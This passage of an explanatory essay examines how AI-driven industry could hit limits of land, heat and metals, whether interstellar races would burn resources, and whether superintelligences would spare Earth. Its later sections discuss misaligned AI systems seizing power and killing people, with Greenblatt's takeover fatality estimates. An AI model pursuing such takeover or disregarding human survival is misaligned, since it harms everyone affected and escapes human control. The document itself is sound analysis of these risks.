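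Industry would reach practical limits sooner. A solar farm produces about 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night. Nuclear power needs much less land, but it adds heat to the planet, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The table shows how much land each doubling would require or how much heat it would produce.

| Doublings | Energy use (today = 1) | Land if all of it came from solar farms | Extra heat if none of it came from sunlight |
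|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 million km² | 0.04 watts per m² |
| 3 | 8 | 16 million km² | 0.3 watts per m² |
| 4 | 16 | 32 million km² | 0.6 watts per m² |
| 5 | 32 | 64 million km² | 1.3 watts per m² |
| 6 | 64 | 128 million km² | 2.5 watts per m² |
| 7 | 128 | 256 million km² | 5 watts per m² |
| 8 | 256 | 512 million km² | 10 watts per m² |

The world's crops cover about 16 million square kilometres, and deserts, bare rock and other barren land cover about 28 million. Solar farms could fill all the barren land in fewer than four doublings and nearly all the ice-free land in about six. Better panels, packed more tightly in sunny places, might produce four times as much electricity per square metre, but that would allow only two more doublings.

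Waste heat would reach one watt per square metre of Earth's surface if energy use grew to about 25 times its present level, which would take fewer than five doublings. One watt per square metre is about a third of the heating that people have caused so far by changing the atmosphere, and it would eventually warm the planet by around 0.8°C. After seven doublings, the warming would be about 4°C. Burning coal would heat the planet much sooner, because carbon dioxide keeps trapping heat for centuries after the coal is burned.

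Solar panels avoid some of this heat because they use sunlight that was arriving anyway, but they are darker than sand. If pale desert absorbs 65% of the sunlight and a panel absorbs 90%, the panel adds about as much heat as it supplies in electricity. Panels floating on the ocean, which is already dark, would add little heat and take no farmland, though they would have to withstand salt and storms.

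Warming of several degrees would harm crops long before it harmed chips. Each faction would also have little reason to limit its power generation, because it would get all the power from an extra reactor while the heat spread over everyone.

### What would bind first

The next table gives the number of doublings from the world's present use of each resource. The figures for water, land and metals are rough calculations from standard statistics, so they are order-of-magnitude estimates rather than forecasts.

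| Resource | When it would bind | Do people need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Factory capacity | Already, for memory chips and gas turbines | Yes, for things like pumps and tractors |
| Fresh water | Already in some dry regions; worldwide after about four doublings of industrial use | Yes, mainly for crops |
| Land | After about four doublings of energy use, if solar farms fill barren land first | Yes, for food and homes |
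| Metals | After four or five doublings for copper; much later for iron and aluminium | Some, and old metal can be reused |
| Heat | After five to seven doublings of energy use | Yes, because crops and people need a tolerable climate |

Factory capacity runs short first, but it is also the easiest to expand. Water supply is harder to expand, though an industry with plenty of energy could desalinate seawater. Replacing all the water people now take from rivers, lakes and wells would use about half of today's electricity, not counting the electricity needed to pump it inland. A faction with a hundred times today's electricity could easily do this for itself, but farmers far from the coast probably could not afford desalinated water.

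Mines produce about 23 million tonnes of copper a year, and the United States Geological Survey puts known reserves at about a billion tonnes. If output doubled every year, those reserves would run out between the fourth and fifth doublings. Poorer deposits might allow two or three more doublings, and aluminium can replace copper in most cables.

Shortages of oil and natural gas could reduce food supplies before a shortage of land does. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, which would take only two or three doublings. Tractors and food lorries run mostly on diesel. About half of the world's people depend on food grown with nitrogen fertilizer, which manufacturers make from natural gas. In the First World War, arms makers used up the nitrates German farmers needed. Factions that bought up fuel and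 gas could shrink the harvest in a similar way without building on any farmland.

The ranking also assumes that industry uses the emptiest land first, but builders prefer flat ground near roads, water and power lines, which is usually farmland. Rivalry makes this worse, because a faction can't count on using its enemy's desert. Germany, for example, has no desert, and supplying its present energy use from solar farms would take about a tenth of the country. A faction confined there would run out of land between the third and fourth doubling of energy use.

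### How fast could machine industry double?

These limits would be distant if industry kept growing at its present rate. The IEA expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. If that use kept tripling every five years, it would match all the energy people use today in about 34 years. If it kept growing by 50% a year, as it did in 2025, it would take about 18 years.

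Factories that could build more factories without human workers might grow much faster. Binder estimates how fast from American input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore needed to make aluminium and the aluminium needed to make an aircraft. A computer can use these tables to calculate the fastest rate at which the industries together could copy themselves. With 2017 production methods and robots in place of workers, output would double in about a year, or in under two years if construction time is included.

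Today's economy grows slowly partly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An automated economy could reinvest nearly everything. Binder finds that even if it reinvested only half, the economy and the supply of goods for people would both double every 20 months.

The start could still be dangerous. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people consume 80. If its owners reinvest half of output, consumption drops to 50 units and returns to 80 after about 14 months. If an arms race pushes reinvestment to 95%, consumption drops to 5 units and takes more than four years to return to 80. The example exaggerates how fast consumption would fall, because a wheat harvest can't be turned into steel. But Binder expects investors to first outbid everyone else for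 machinery and builders, making physical goods more expensive before they get cheaper.

The research group Forethought expects growth to speed up. Its 2025 article *The industrial explosion* estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, 13 doublings would take less than six years instead of 13. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases. AI systems first direct human workers, then robot factories copy themselves, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. They discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week. No factory has come close to that speed, though living things can reach it when they have plenty of food.

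One reader of the Forethought article reasonably objected that solar-powered factories couldn't double so quickly because of the energy needed to build them. A solar panel in a sunny place takes about a year to produce as much energy as was used to make it. Even if factories used all their energy to make new panels, the energy supply would take about eight months to double. If half went to robots and buildings, it would take about 17 months. Doubling in a week would require a different source of power, or panels that produced the energy used to make them within days.

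### Mines, building sites and permits

Binder's rates apply to an economy that already has its robots. In 2025 the world made only about 16,000 humanoid robots, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Their joints need high-precision gears called reducers, and the world's entire supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. If demand soared at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030.

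These estimates assume that ordinary people manage the expansion and largely set aside robots that build robots, so they are a better guide to the first few years than to what follows. Wartime production shows that urgency has a limited effect. During the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, but the synthetic rubber industry still took four years to build from almost nothing.

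Electricity generation would probably grow more slowly than the number of robots. Binder expects it to double in about four years and again in another two. If it then doubled every one to two years, solar farms would fill the world's barren land some 11 to 15 years after AI could do all the work, when generation reached about 90 times today's level. The schedule comes from American data, and a poor country would start with fewer machine tools.

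Mining may be slower still, since a new mine has typically taken more than a decade to go from discovery to production. Binder replies that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so industry could pay much more for metals and barely slow down. That answers the objection about cost better than the one about time, because a company could pay ten times the price for copper and still have to wait for a new mine. Robots working day and night could shorten the digging, and much of the rest of the wait is for surveys, finance and permits.

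Permits depend on politics. Watten and colleagues note that about 70% of Americans oppose having a data centre near them and that many towns have temporarily banned new ones, so local people can evidently still refuse. Binder doubts that refusal could last everywhere, because a country that allowed robot factories would soon be far richer and better armed than one that didn't. An arms race would add to the pressure to allow them, as it does with the special economic zones in *AI 2027*.

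### Would moving into orbit spare the ground?

Several companies want to put data centres in space. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for clusters of satellites carrying its AI chips, with two prototypes due to launch by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites. In the right orbit, sunlight is almost constant, and Google says a solar panel can produce up to eight times as much energy there as on the ground. The computers would need no farmland or cooling water, and their waste heat would radiate into space.

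Satellites have no air or water to carry that heat away, so they have to radiate it from large panels. A gigawatt of computing at room temperature needs more than a square kilometre of radiator, even if both sides face cold space, and about three square kilometres of solar panels. Launching all this is expensive, but Google thought orbital data centres might roughly match the energy costs of those on the ground if launch prices fell to about $200 per kilogram, which it expected by the mid-2030s.

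If a satellite weighs 10 kilograms per kilowatt and a rocket carries 100 tonnes, moving all the computing in today's data centres to orbit would take about 5,500 flights, which a rich company could manage over some years. Launching enough equipment to use as much energy as people use now would take two million flights, or 55 years at a hundred launches a day. Much of the computing could therefore move to orbit, but heavy industry would have to stay on Earth until machines could build with material from the Moon or asteroids.

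Reflective Disequilibrium argues that self-replicating robots would be more profitable on Earth at first, and that space would become more attractive as energy production approached Earth's limits. If so, expansion into space would be late to relieve the pressure on land, perhaps coming after solar farms had spread across much of the farmland. Cheap launches could bring it forward. In the long run, collectors in space could gather far more sunlight than Earth receives, and could even enclose the Sun.

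But moving computers into orbit frees land for people only if nobody else wants that land. A faction in an arms race could put computers in orbit and still build weapons factories on the fields below, especially if a rival could shoot the satellites down. Beaming power from orbit to Earth would also bring back the heat problem, because every watt used here would warm the planet just as a watt from a nuclear reactor does.

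## Would a race to expand into space use up most of what it reached?

Machines that could build more machines out of asteroids could eventually do the same around other stars. Rival AI factions that got that far might race each other across the galaxy, and some writers fear that they would use up most of what they found to stay ahead. The name for this fear and the mathematics behind it come from the economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). The colonists in Hanson's analysis could be people, machines or anything else that can settle a star and multiply.

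### Why the fastest colonists end up in front

Hanson pictures space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later launches seeds of its own. In a version for general readers, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson says a seed might be as small as a grain of pollen or as big as a battleship. Nobody could easily enforce a claim to an empty star system against ships moving at a large fraction of the speed of light, so in the model the first seed to land gets the oasis.

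The number of seeds that one colony delivers to the next set of oases is

G = R(T − x/v) / (C A)

The symbols mean:

- T is the time from one landing to the next generation's landing.
- x is the distance each seed flies, and v is its speed, so T − x/v is the time the colony spends growing before launch.
- R is the stock of resources the colony builds up in that time, after paying for its launch equipment.
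- C is the cost of launching one more seed.
- A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the flight.

The colony launches R/C seeds, of which R/(AC) survive. Faster or tougher seeds take more resources to build, and fewer seeds survive longer flights.

A line of colonists advances a distance x every T years. The colonists at the frontier are those with the highest average speed that doesn't make them die out. In symbols, they maximize x/T subject to G ≥ 1.

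Suppose seeds fly at half the speed of light and half of those still flying fail every five light-years. A colony grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once it has used the easiest materials. In each row of the table, the seeds fly just far enough that one survives on average.

| Years spent growing | Seeds launched | Distance flown (light-years) | Years from landing to landing | Average speed (light = 100%) |
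|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| 20 | 64 | 30 | 80 | 37.5% |
| 30 | 256 | 40 | 110 | 36% |
| 50 | 1,024 | 50 | 150 | 33% |

Colonists who stay for 50 years can launch 16 times as many seeds as those who leave after 20, but they fall behind by about four light-years every century. Some colonists leave earlier than others. If their descendants keep the same habits, the colonists farthest out will eventually be those whose habits move them outward fastest, even if nobody is trying to win a race.

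The same reasoning explains why, on average, only one seed from each frontier colony founds a new colony. Suppose colonists wait 30 years and then send their 256 seeds only 30 light-years. Four seeds survive, so these colonists multiply, but they advance at only 33% of light speed. Relatives who gave up the extra survivors to leave earlier or fly farther would overtake them, so colonies at the frontier have none to spare. Similarly, an oak that drops thousands of acorns may leave only one grown oak.

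Colonists also have a reason to put a lot of resources into each seed. Suppose tougher seeds had half as many fatal accidents per light-year. On a flight that only one plain seed in 64 survives, eight tougher seeds would do the work of 64 plain ones, so a colony could put eight times the resources into each without using more in total. On a flight that only one plain seed in a trillion survives, Hanson calculates that a million tougher seeds would do the work of a trillion plain ones.

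### What the racers leave behind

Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". A frontier colony takes only what it can use quickly, so it might strip a metal-rich asteroid but wouldn't spend ten thousand years taking a planet apart.

Hanson developed the model partly to explain why the sky looks so empty. Astronomers who surveyed 230 nearby Sun-like stars found that the matter around each star was catching less than 1% of its light. According to the model, colonists could have passed through long ago and left nearly all of that light unused. So the paper that gave "burning the cosmic commons" its name predicts vast unused resources behind the frontier.

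Others might later use those resources. Hanson mentions that a second, slower wave could follow the first colonists and live on what grew too slowly to interest them. In the 2008 essay, Hanson adds that a few frontier colonists might stop advancing and settle. Leaving them a tiny share of each colony's resources would hardly slow the others down, and the few who stayed could repopulate the whole region. They would also be hard to remove, because an invasion across interstellar space would probably use more resources than the conquered system was worth.

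Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that the essay's assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years, but he doesn't present this scenario as the most likely future. The essay assumes, among other things, that technology has stopped improving, that colonists spread through many short hops, and that their habits persist from one generation to the next.

### Could colonists race first and use the resources later?

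Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that selection for speed need not remove colonists who care about something else. He imagined two civilizations setting out at about the same time. One wants to fill star systems with people leading happy lives, and the other, the Locusts, only wants to expand. The first civilization can copy everything the Locusts do until it reaches the most distant accessible galaxies, and then turn to making people happy.

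Its probes would need to carry some extra instructions. Shulman guessed that the added weight might slow them by one part in a trillion. After a journey of ten billion light-years, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind.

Animals that spread for millions of generations would change along the way, but a machine can keep several copies of its goals and correct any that differ from the rest. The reachable part of space is also too small for such tiny handicaps to add up. Because the universe is expanding and carrying distant galaxies out of reach, probes can only ever get to those within some billions of light-years.

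Hanson replied that the patient strategy could work for colonists who controlled much of the early frontier, but that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

This argument is mainly about who would own the remaining resources. Like the Locusts, the patient colonists would burn resources as long as extra speed gave them an advantage. But they would stop sooner than the Locusts, because burning the last few star systems would gain them nothing.

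In *Video and transcript of talk on “Can goodness compete?”* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a related distinction between rivals that want resources for some further purpose and True Locusts, which like burning things. Rivals with a further purpose would all prefer a slower race, so they have a reason to make a deal. Bostrom's pi-calculating system belongs in this group, since it would rather turn a star into computers than into rocket exhaust. True Locusts have no reason to stop, and Carlsmith compares trying to cooperate with them to trying to cooperate with a leopard.

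### How much speed can energy buy?

The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in a 2026 forum exchange that Hanson never estimates what fraction of resources the racers would use up, and that it could be less than a millionth. A race across the galaxy at nearly the speed of light would take about 100,000 years, and the Sun will shine for roughly another five billion. If the racers used all the Sun's light during the race, they would use up 0.002% of what remained.

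In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) works out how quickly extra energy stops being useful. Suppose a group turns a fraction f of its resources into probes and converts the rest entirely into energy to launch them. Each kilogram of probe then gets the energy contained in (1 − f)/f kilograms of matter, and its speed is

v = c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light.

| Share of resources burned for energy | Speed (light = 100%) | Years to travel 100,000 light-years |
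|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 115,470 |
| 90% | 99.5% | 100,504 |
| 99% | 99.995% | 100,005 |

Going from 50% to 90% of what the group sets aside for the launch saves about 15,000 years, but going from 90% to 99% saves only about 500. The amount set aside could be a tiny part of what the group owns.

The launch itself need not use much of a star's energy. A ship with a payload of 500 tonnes, a perfect engine and enough fuel to stop at the other end would weigh about 10,000 tonnes. Accelerating it to 99.5% of light speed would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in a fiftieth of a second. A faction could send one to each of a hundred billion stars with the energy the Sun gives off in about 67 years, if it wasted none.

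However, the energy needed depends heavily on the engine. With a good fusion rocket, the fuel for stopping would be so heavy that launching a single ship at 99.5% of light speed would take nearly three years of sunlight, compared with less than eight seconds of sunlight at 87%. Racers with such engines would have to fly more slowly or brake another way, such as with a magnetic sail that drags against the thin gas between the stars.

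That gas is also a hazard. At 94% of light speed, it would heat the front of a ship with about 150 kilowatts per square metre, over a hundred times the strength of sunlight near Earth. Sandberg calculates that a metre-wide cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, though a long, thin ship could go faster before getting that hot. A grain of dust could do as much damage as a bomb. Heavier shields help, but a ship carrying them needs more energy to accelerate and more fuel to stop.

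Sandberg concludes that the resources used for speed would be very small compared with what the colonists could reach. To collect a hundred million times as much energy, they would need a region only 464 times as wide, because volume grows with the cube of width.

Ord also doubts that colonists would make enough hops for selection to turn them into Locusts. If a ship could cross the galaxy in one or two hops, its descendants' habits would have little time to change. Hanson assumes that long flights are so dangerous that frequent stops are the fastest way to travel. Ord thinks that danger is more of a problem for travel between galaxies.

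### Why more ships could waste more than faster ones

The forum exchange began with a post by the computer scientist Wei Dai, *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought, though not confidently, that factions could send huge numbers of probes at nearly full speed using a small fraction of their resources, so burning more would not help. Dai replied that a faction could still gain by sending more ships, including warships, and described a simple contest to show how much of the resources this might use up.

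Two rivals, A and B, each own half of one galaxy. They compete for a second galaxy by burning amounts cₐ and c_b of what they own, and they divide it in proportion to what each has burned. With each galaxy worth 1, A ends up with

U = (0.5 − cₐ) + cₐ / (cₐ + c_b)

A keeps burning more until one more unit wins exactly one unit of the new galaxy, which happens when

c_b / (cₐ + c_b)² = 1.

The rivals are identical, so they burn the same amount, c. The condition becomes 1/(4c) = 1, so c = 0.25. Each burns half of its holdings, wins half of the new galaxy and ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split the new galaxy without racing, each would have had the equivalent of one galaxy. The race destroys half of the first galaxy, or a quarter of the two galaxies together.

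Adding rivals would increase the waste, as in the guns-and-butter contest for a fixed prize. Ten rivals with equal shares of the first galaxy would burn 90% of it instead of half.

The speed of light limits how many resources rivals can usefully put into faster ships, but no similar limit applies to building more of them. Once both sides' ships are as fast as they can be, luck partly decides which side reaches a star first, and extra ships improve the odds. Sandberg compares the extra ships to lottery tickets and agrees that rivals could use up any amount of resources this way.

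Dai's formula assumes, and Greenblatt disputes, that a side gains as much from doubling its ships when each side has a million as when each has ten. But if a thousand ships were already heading for a star and most would arrive safely, another thousand might make no difference.

The contest also depends on rivals being able to burn half a galaxy fast enough to help them. A star releases most of its energy over billions of years, and the Sun will turn only about a thousandth of its mass into light. Dai suggests that colonists might release energy much faster by feeding matter to small black holes, which give off radiation. Ord doubts that they could use up a star's long-term energy quickly. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* treats this as an open question and calls the size of the waste "pretty unclear".

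How much is lost also depends on how many times the rivals race. Dai's rivals race once and keep the new galaxy. If they then burned half of that galaxy to win the next one, and so on, the losses would spread across everything they reached. Dai expects colonies in the middle to keep finding tempting new targets nearby. But if ships from the first galaxy could reach nearly everything directly, there would be few later races, and the rivals could burn only a small part of the total.

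### What if the ships fight?

Hanson and Sandberg both assume that a settled star system is safe from conquest. Sandberg reasons that the defenders could destroy their own resources rather than surrender them, leaving the invader with a loss. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space favours defenders at about 80%, but warned that the most efficient structures around a star might be easy targets and so take a lot of resources to defend. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident others are that defenders would win.

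If attackers had the advantage, rivals would fight over settled star systems as well as empty ones. Every settled system would then need weapons for as long as a rival could reach it, so the waste would continue even after rivals had claimed every star.

Fighting could also waste resources even if it destroyed little. Computers need less energy for each calculation when they are colder, and the universe will get much colder. Sandberg cites an estimate that, for this reason, using resources too early can make them 10³⁰ times less valuable. A faction that wanted to compute as much as possible would therefore lose almost all of its potential computation if a war forced it to use its energy now.

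Even the possibility of war could affect who gets what. Dai points out that a reckless faction can credibly threaten to destroy both sides, while a more careful one can't. The careful faction might give up resources to avoid a war, so the reckless side would end up with more even though no resources were destroyed.

Ord used to think Hanson was probably right that an uncoordinated race would waste most of the galaxy's resources, but now, after looking into it, puts the chance at about 30%. Ord also says we are quite ignorant about this and neither side has strong arguments yet. The case that speed alone would waste most of the resources looks weak, because extra energy adds so little speed. Fighting and sending ever more ships are more plausible ways to waste them.

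### What it means for people at the starting point

People on Earth might not be better off if the factions were in a hurry to leave. Hanson finds that colonists who behaved like those at the frontier would generally not set out until growth at home had begun to slow. In the example, they stay for 20 years because their industry is still growing quickly. By the same reasoning, factions in our solar system would first use the materials that let them grow fastest.

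Sandberg gives two more reasons to stay for a while. On a trip of a billion light-years, waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves the ship's speed by one part in a billion. Resources also decide who wins, because the richer of two groups with the same technology can send faster ships to all the same places. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with most of a solar system's resources heads straight for a star 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A weaker group would take 361 years if it left at once, but only 214 if it first gathered resources from nearby stars.

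The race could therefore make resources near the starting point especially valuable. Metal from a nearby mine, for example, would be worth far more than usual if it helped a faction reach thousands of stars before its rivals.

The share of the galaxy that a race would waste is a poor guide to what would happen to people. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a race could waste only a millionth of the solar system's resources and still take everything people live on. Wasting half of a distant galaxy might not affect them at all. The things people need are also more like Hanson's kindling than the slow-burning trunks, because shallow ores, level ground and daylight are easy to use quickly, while most of the Sun's energy is not.

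People would probably have to agree on rules before the first capable ships left. Hanson thinks that while the home economy is still growing fast, richer and more advanced ships launched later could overtake anyone who broke them. As growth slows, that threat weakens, and colonists far enough away no longer have to worry about punishment from home. Forethought proposes that every probe carry a "nightwatchman", an AI system that would enforce limits on racing wherever the probe landed and make sure any new probes carried a copy. But a fault shared by every nightwatchman could endanger all the colonies at once.

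Hanson's model leaves out much that matters early in the race, including changing technology at the start and possible property rights and cooperation among colonies, which Hanson left for later research. The model also assumes that the first seed to reach each oasis finds nobody there, so it doesn't cover what colonists would do at a star where people already lived.

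## Would competing superintelligences leave Earth and its sunlight to people?

A popular reason for hope is that space contains so much energy and matter that superintelligent AI systems would have no need for Earth. Earth catches only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and almost all the rest goes off into empty space. That fraction is the area of the disc Earth blocks, which has a radius of 6,400 kilometres, divided by the area of the sphere that sunlight spreads over at Earth's distance, which has a radius of 150 million kilometres.

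### Why a tiny price might still be too high

Eliezer Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that an AI system would need a reason to give up even a tiny share of its resources. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's wealth, which was about $170 billion, is $77. Arnault could easily send $77 to any particular stranger, but has no reason to. An AI system that gave people's welfare no weight would likewise have no reason to leave them Earth's sunlight. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people would have enough to trade for it, either.

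Readers objected to the Arnault example. Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, so it would have been correct to guess that someone so rich would spare something for the less fortunate. Sending $77 to everyone would also cost over $600 billion, whereas an AI system would have only one Earth to spare. And people would be asking to keep something they already have, which most of us find easier to grant than a request for a gift. Yudkowsky's point survives these objections because Arnault gives to causes he cares about. The solar system is so large that an AI system would give up little by sparing Earth, but it would do so only if it cared about people or had some other use for them.

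Superintelligences that cared enough about people could support them with a small part of the solar system. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive needs about 800 gigawatts, or 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. That figure includes only the energy in their food. The world's cropland receives roughly 4,000 times as much power in sunlight.

Yudkowsky argues that companies would not stop building AI even if most systems were satisfied with far less than a whole star. If a company's AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would consider it a failure and build another. A modest system might also build an ambitious one to do its work. If nine out of ten factions were modest, they would protect Earth from the tenth only if they were willing to stop it.

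### What a shell around the Sun would do to Earth

A Dyson shell is a structure that surrounds a star and captures its light. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that advanced aliens might take apart a planet like Jupiter and spread its material around their star in a layer two or three metres thick. He reasoned that an industry growing by only 1% a year would be a trillion times larger after about 3,000 years, and would need far more energy than one planet receives from its star. Most engineers now imagine a swarm of separate collectors instead of a solid shell.

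A shell around the Sun inside Earth's orbit would block Earth's sunlight unless the builders left a gap. Even with a gap, Earth could still overheat, because nearly all the energy a shell captures eventually leaves it as heat. If that heat spread evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy in infrared as it now gets from sunlight, on top of the sunlight coming through the gap. Doubling Earth's energy supply would warm it by about 50°C.

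A shell of solar panels outside Earth's orbit would let sunlight reach Earth but trap heat. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports a calculation that a complete shell would warm Earth by 140°C. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that a partial shell at about twice Earth's distance from the Sun would generate 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3°C.

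So giving up half a billionth of the Sun's light is only the minimum needed to spare Earth. The builders would also have to point their waste heat elsewhere or shade the planet. That might still take only a small share of the resources of anyone who owned a star, but they would have to do it on purpose, because a complete shell would otherwise destroy Earth even if nobody intended it to.

AI systems might want the Sun's matter as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) argues that they would need that matter to build computers and predicts that they will turn most of the Sun into machines within 10,000 years. People would then need an artificial source of light.

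### The energy in living things

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), points out that plants and animals are a source of energy. Soares recalls, without having checked recently, that burning the living matter on a square metre gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area.

That is about right for land. Standard estimates put the dry weight of all living things at roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes, nearly all of it on land. Burning it all would release about 2 × 10²² joules, eight or nine times the energy of the sunlight that falls on the land in a day. That would meet people's current energy use for about 35 years. The Sun emits as much in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

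A faction that was short of fuel early in a race could therefore gain a lot by burning the forests, while a faction with a Dyson shell would gain almost nothing. Soares thinks a truly indifferent system would burn them in either case, as long as the wood contained more energy than the system would use to collect it, since it could harvest the Sun and the forests at the same time. But a robot cutting down trees can't also be building solar panels, so the forests might last until robots had nothing more useful to do.

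Soares says an AI system might also kill everyone to stop people from building a second superintelligence, which would be an attack rather than a shortage. Carl Shulman replied that guarding people would take little energy, since even several superintelligent guards per person would not use much compared with the people's own bodies.

### Would slight concern be enough?

In a comment on Soares's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that killing everyone would gain an AI system only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Most of that gain would come from expanding sooner, since keeping Earth livable might slow the system's expansion a little. Christiano guessed the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

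Because leaving Earth and its sunlight to people would take such a small share of an AI system's resources, even a very weak preference could decide what happens to them. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on protecting animals, honouring gods they doubt exist and many other things that most of them hardly care about. An AI system trained on human writing and built to work with people might well pick up a slight concern for them.

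A superintelligence might also have selfish reasons to keep people alive. If it later met aliens who valued humanity, it could offer to keep people safe in exchange for something it wanted. It might also fear that other powerful beings would refuse to deal with a system that had killed its makers. One reader doubted that they would refuse, because a superintelligence might think no worse of another for killing people than for crushing rocks. Soares thinks a trade with aliens is plausible, but expects the system to store scans of people's brains for them instead of keeping people alive.

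Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Christiano mainly about how likely AI is to care slightly about people. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A* (2023), Yudkowsky agrees that very little concern would be enough but thinks it would be as hard to create as complete concern. He compares this to running Windows on a computer for only a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require someone to write all of Windows. *Resources for Chapter 5*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI is unlikely to care about people "even a small amount".

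The Windows comparison is strong if an AI system's concern for people has to be exactly right, because a system with slightly different values might replace people with something that fit those values better. It is weaker if people only need the system to leave them alone. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so both sides are guessing from how humans and much weaker AI systems acquired their goals.

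A system can also care about people, but too little to keep them alive. Suppose it would spend at most the equivalent of $1 to keep someone alive. That is enough while air and food are freely available, but not once its factories have used up the air and it would have to build that person a sealed house.

### How many people might die

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough personal estimate that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die on average, with a 25% chance of everyone dying. In 2023 Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that AI systems would kill more than 99% of people, changed it to about a third after a little more thought, and later lowered it to 20%.

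Greenblatt starts with an 85% chance that the AI systems have a slight motive to keep people alive and an 80% chance that a slight motive is enough, or about 70% for both. Greenblatt also gives a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, which would probably be enough by itself. After some adjustments, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Most of the other deaths would come from the takeover itself, and some from systems that actively want to kill or alter people.

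One reader of the post put at no more than 10–15% the chance that an AI system which had seized power would have slight concern for people. The reader argued that if developers could give a system the right kind of concern for people, it probably wouldn't seize power, so the systems that did would mostly be ones whose training had gone badly wrong.

John Clark Levin (2026) expects an AI takeover to kill either very few people or nearly everyone, with an average of about 89% of people dying. Levin doubts that billions of people would do nothing while factories ruined their climate. He expects them to fight, and the AI systems would then either lose or have a reason to kill everyone. If Levin is right, a severe shortage would probably lead to war before it had its full effect, unless people had already lost any means of fighting back.

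Greenblatt's estimates cover all kinds of AI takeover, including by a single system. He gives a combined 20% chance to three reasons why slight concern for people might not be enough to protect them: impatience, irrationality, and an industrial race between AI systems that can't coordinate. In an arms race between AI factions, slight concern could usually fall short. If it always did, people would have to rely on the 30% chance of strong concern, and industrial growth would kill a large share of them in roughly 70% of cases instead of 25%. This calculation is crude because the factions might still make a deal or prefer to grow slowly.

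### The price is highest at the start

If the factions already collected all of the Sun's energy, sparing Earth would mean giving up half a billionth of their resources. The share is larger when they collect less energy in space, as the table shows. The last column assumes that they keep eight billion people in shelters and turn electricity into food with 10% efficiency, which would take 8 trillion watts.

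| Energy within the factions' reach | Share lost by leaving Earth its sunlight | Share needed to feed everyone in shelters |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | All of it | 1 in 20,000 |
| The same, plus an equal amount from space | Half | 1 in 40,000 |
| The same, plus 1,000 times as much from space | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| 1% of the Sun's output | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 500 billion |
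| All of the Sun's output | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 50 trillion |

Today's economy is at an earlier stage than the first row of the table. It uses about 20 trillion watts, so feeding everyone in shelters would take 40% of its energy. Nearly all the world's power stations, mines and chip factories are on Earth, and a faction that stayed away from them would have almost nothing to build with. Even a single system with no rivals might use up Earth's most accessible energy first because, as Yudkowsky says, that would let it expand into space slightly earlier.

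Christiano expects the by-products of rapid industrial growth to ruin the climate, and considers this a more important danger than a Dyson shell. Energy use would have to double another 31 times to go from all the sunlight that reaches Earth to all the light the Sun gives off. Leaving Earth its sunlight would then mean giving up only a tiny share of the available energy, but everyone might already be dead.

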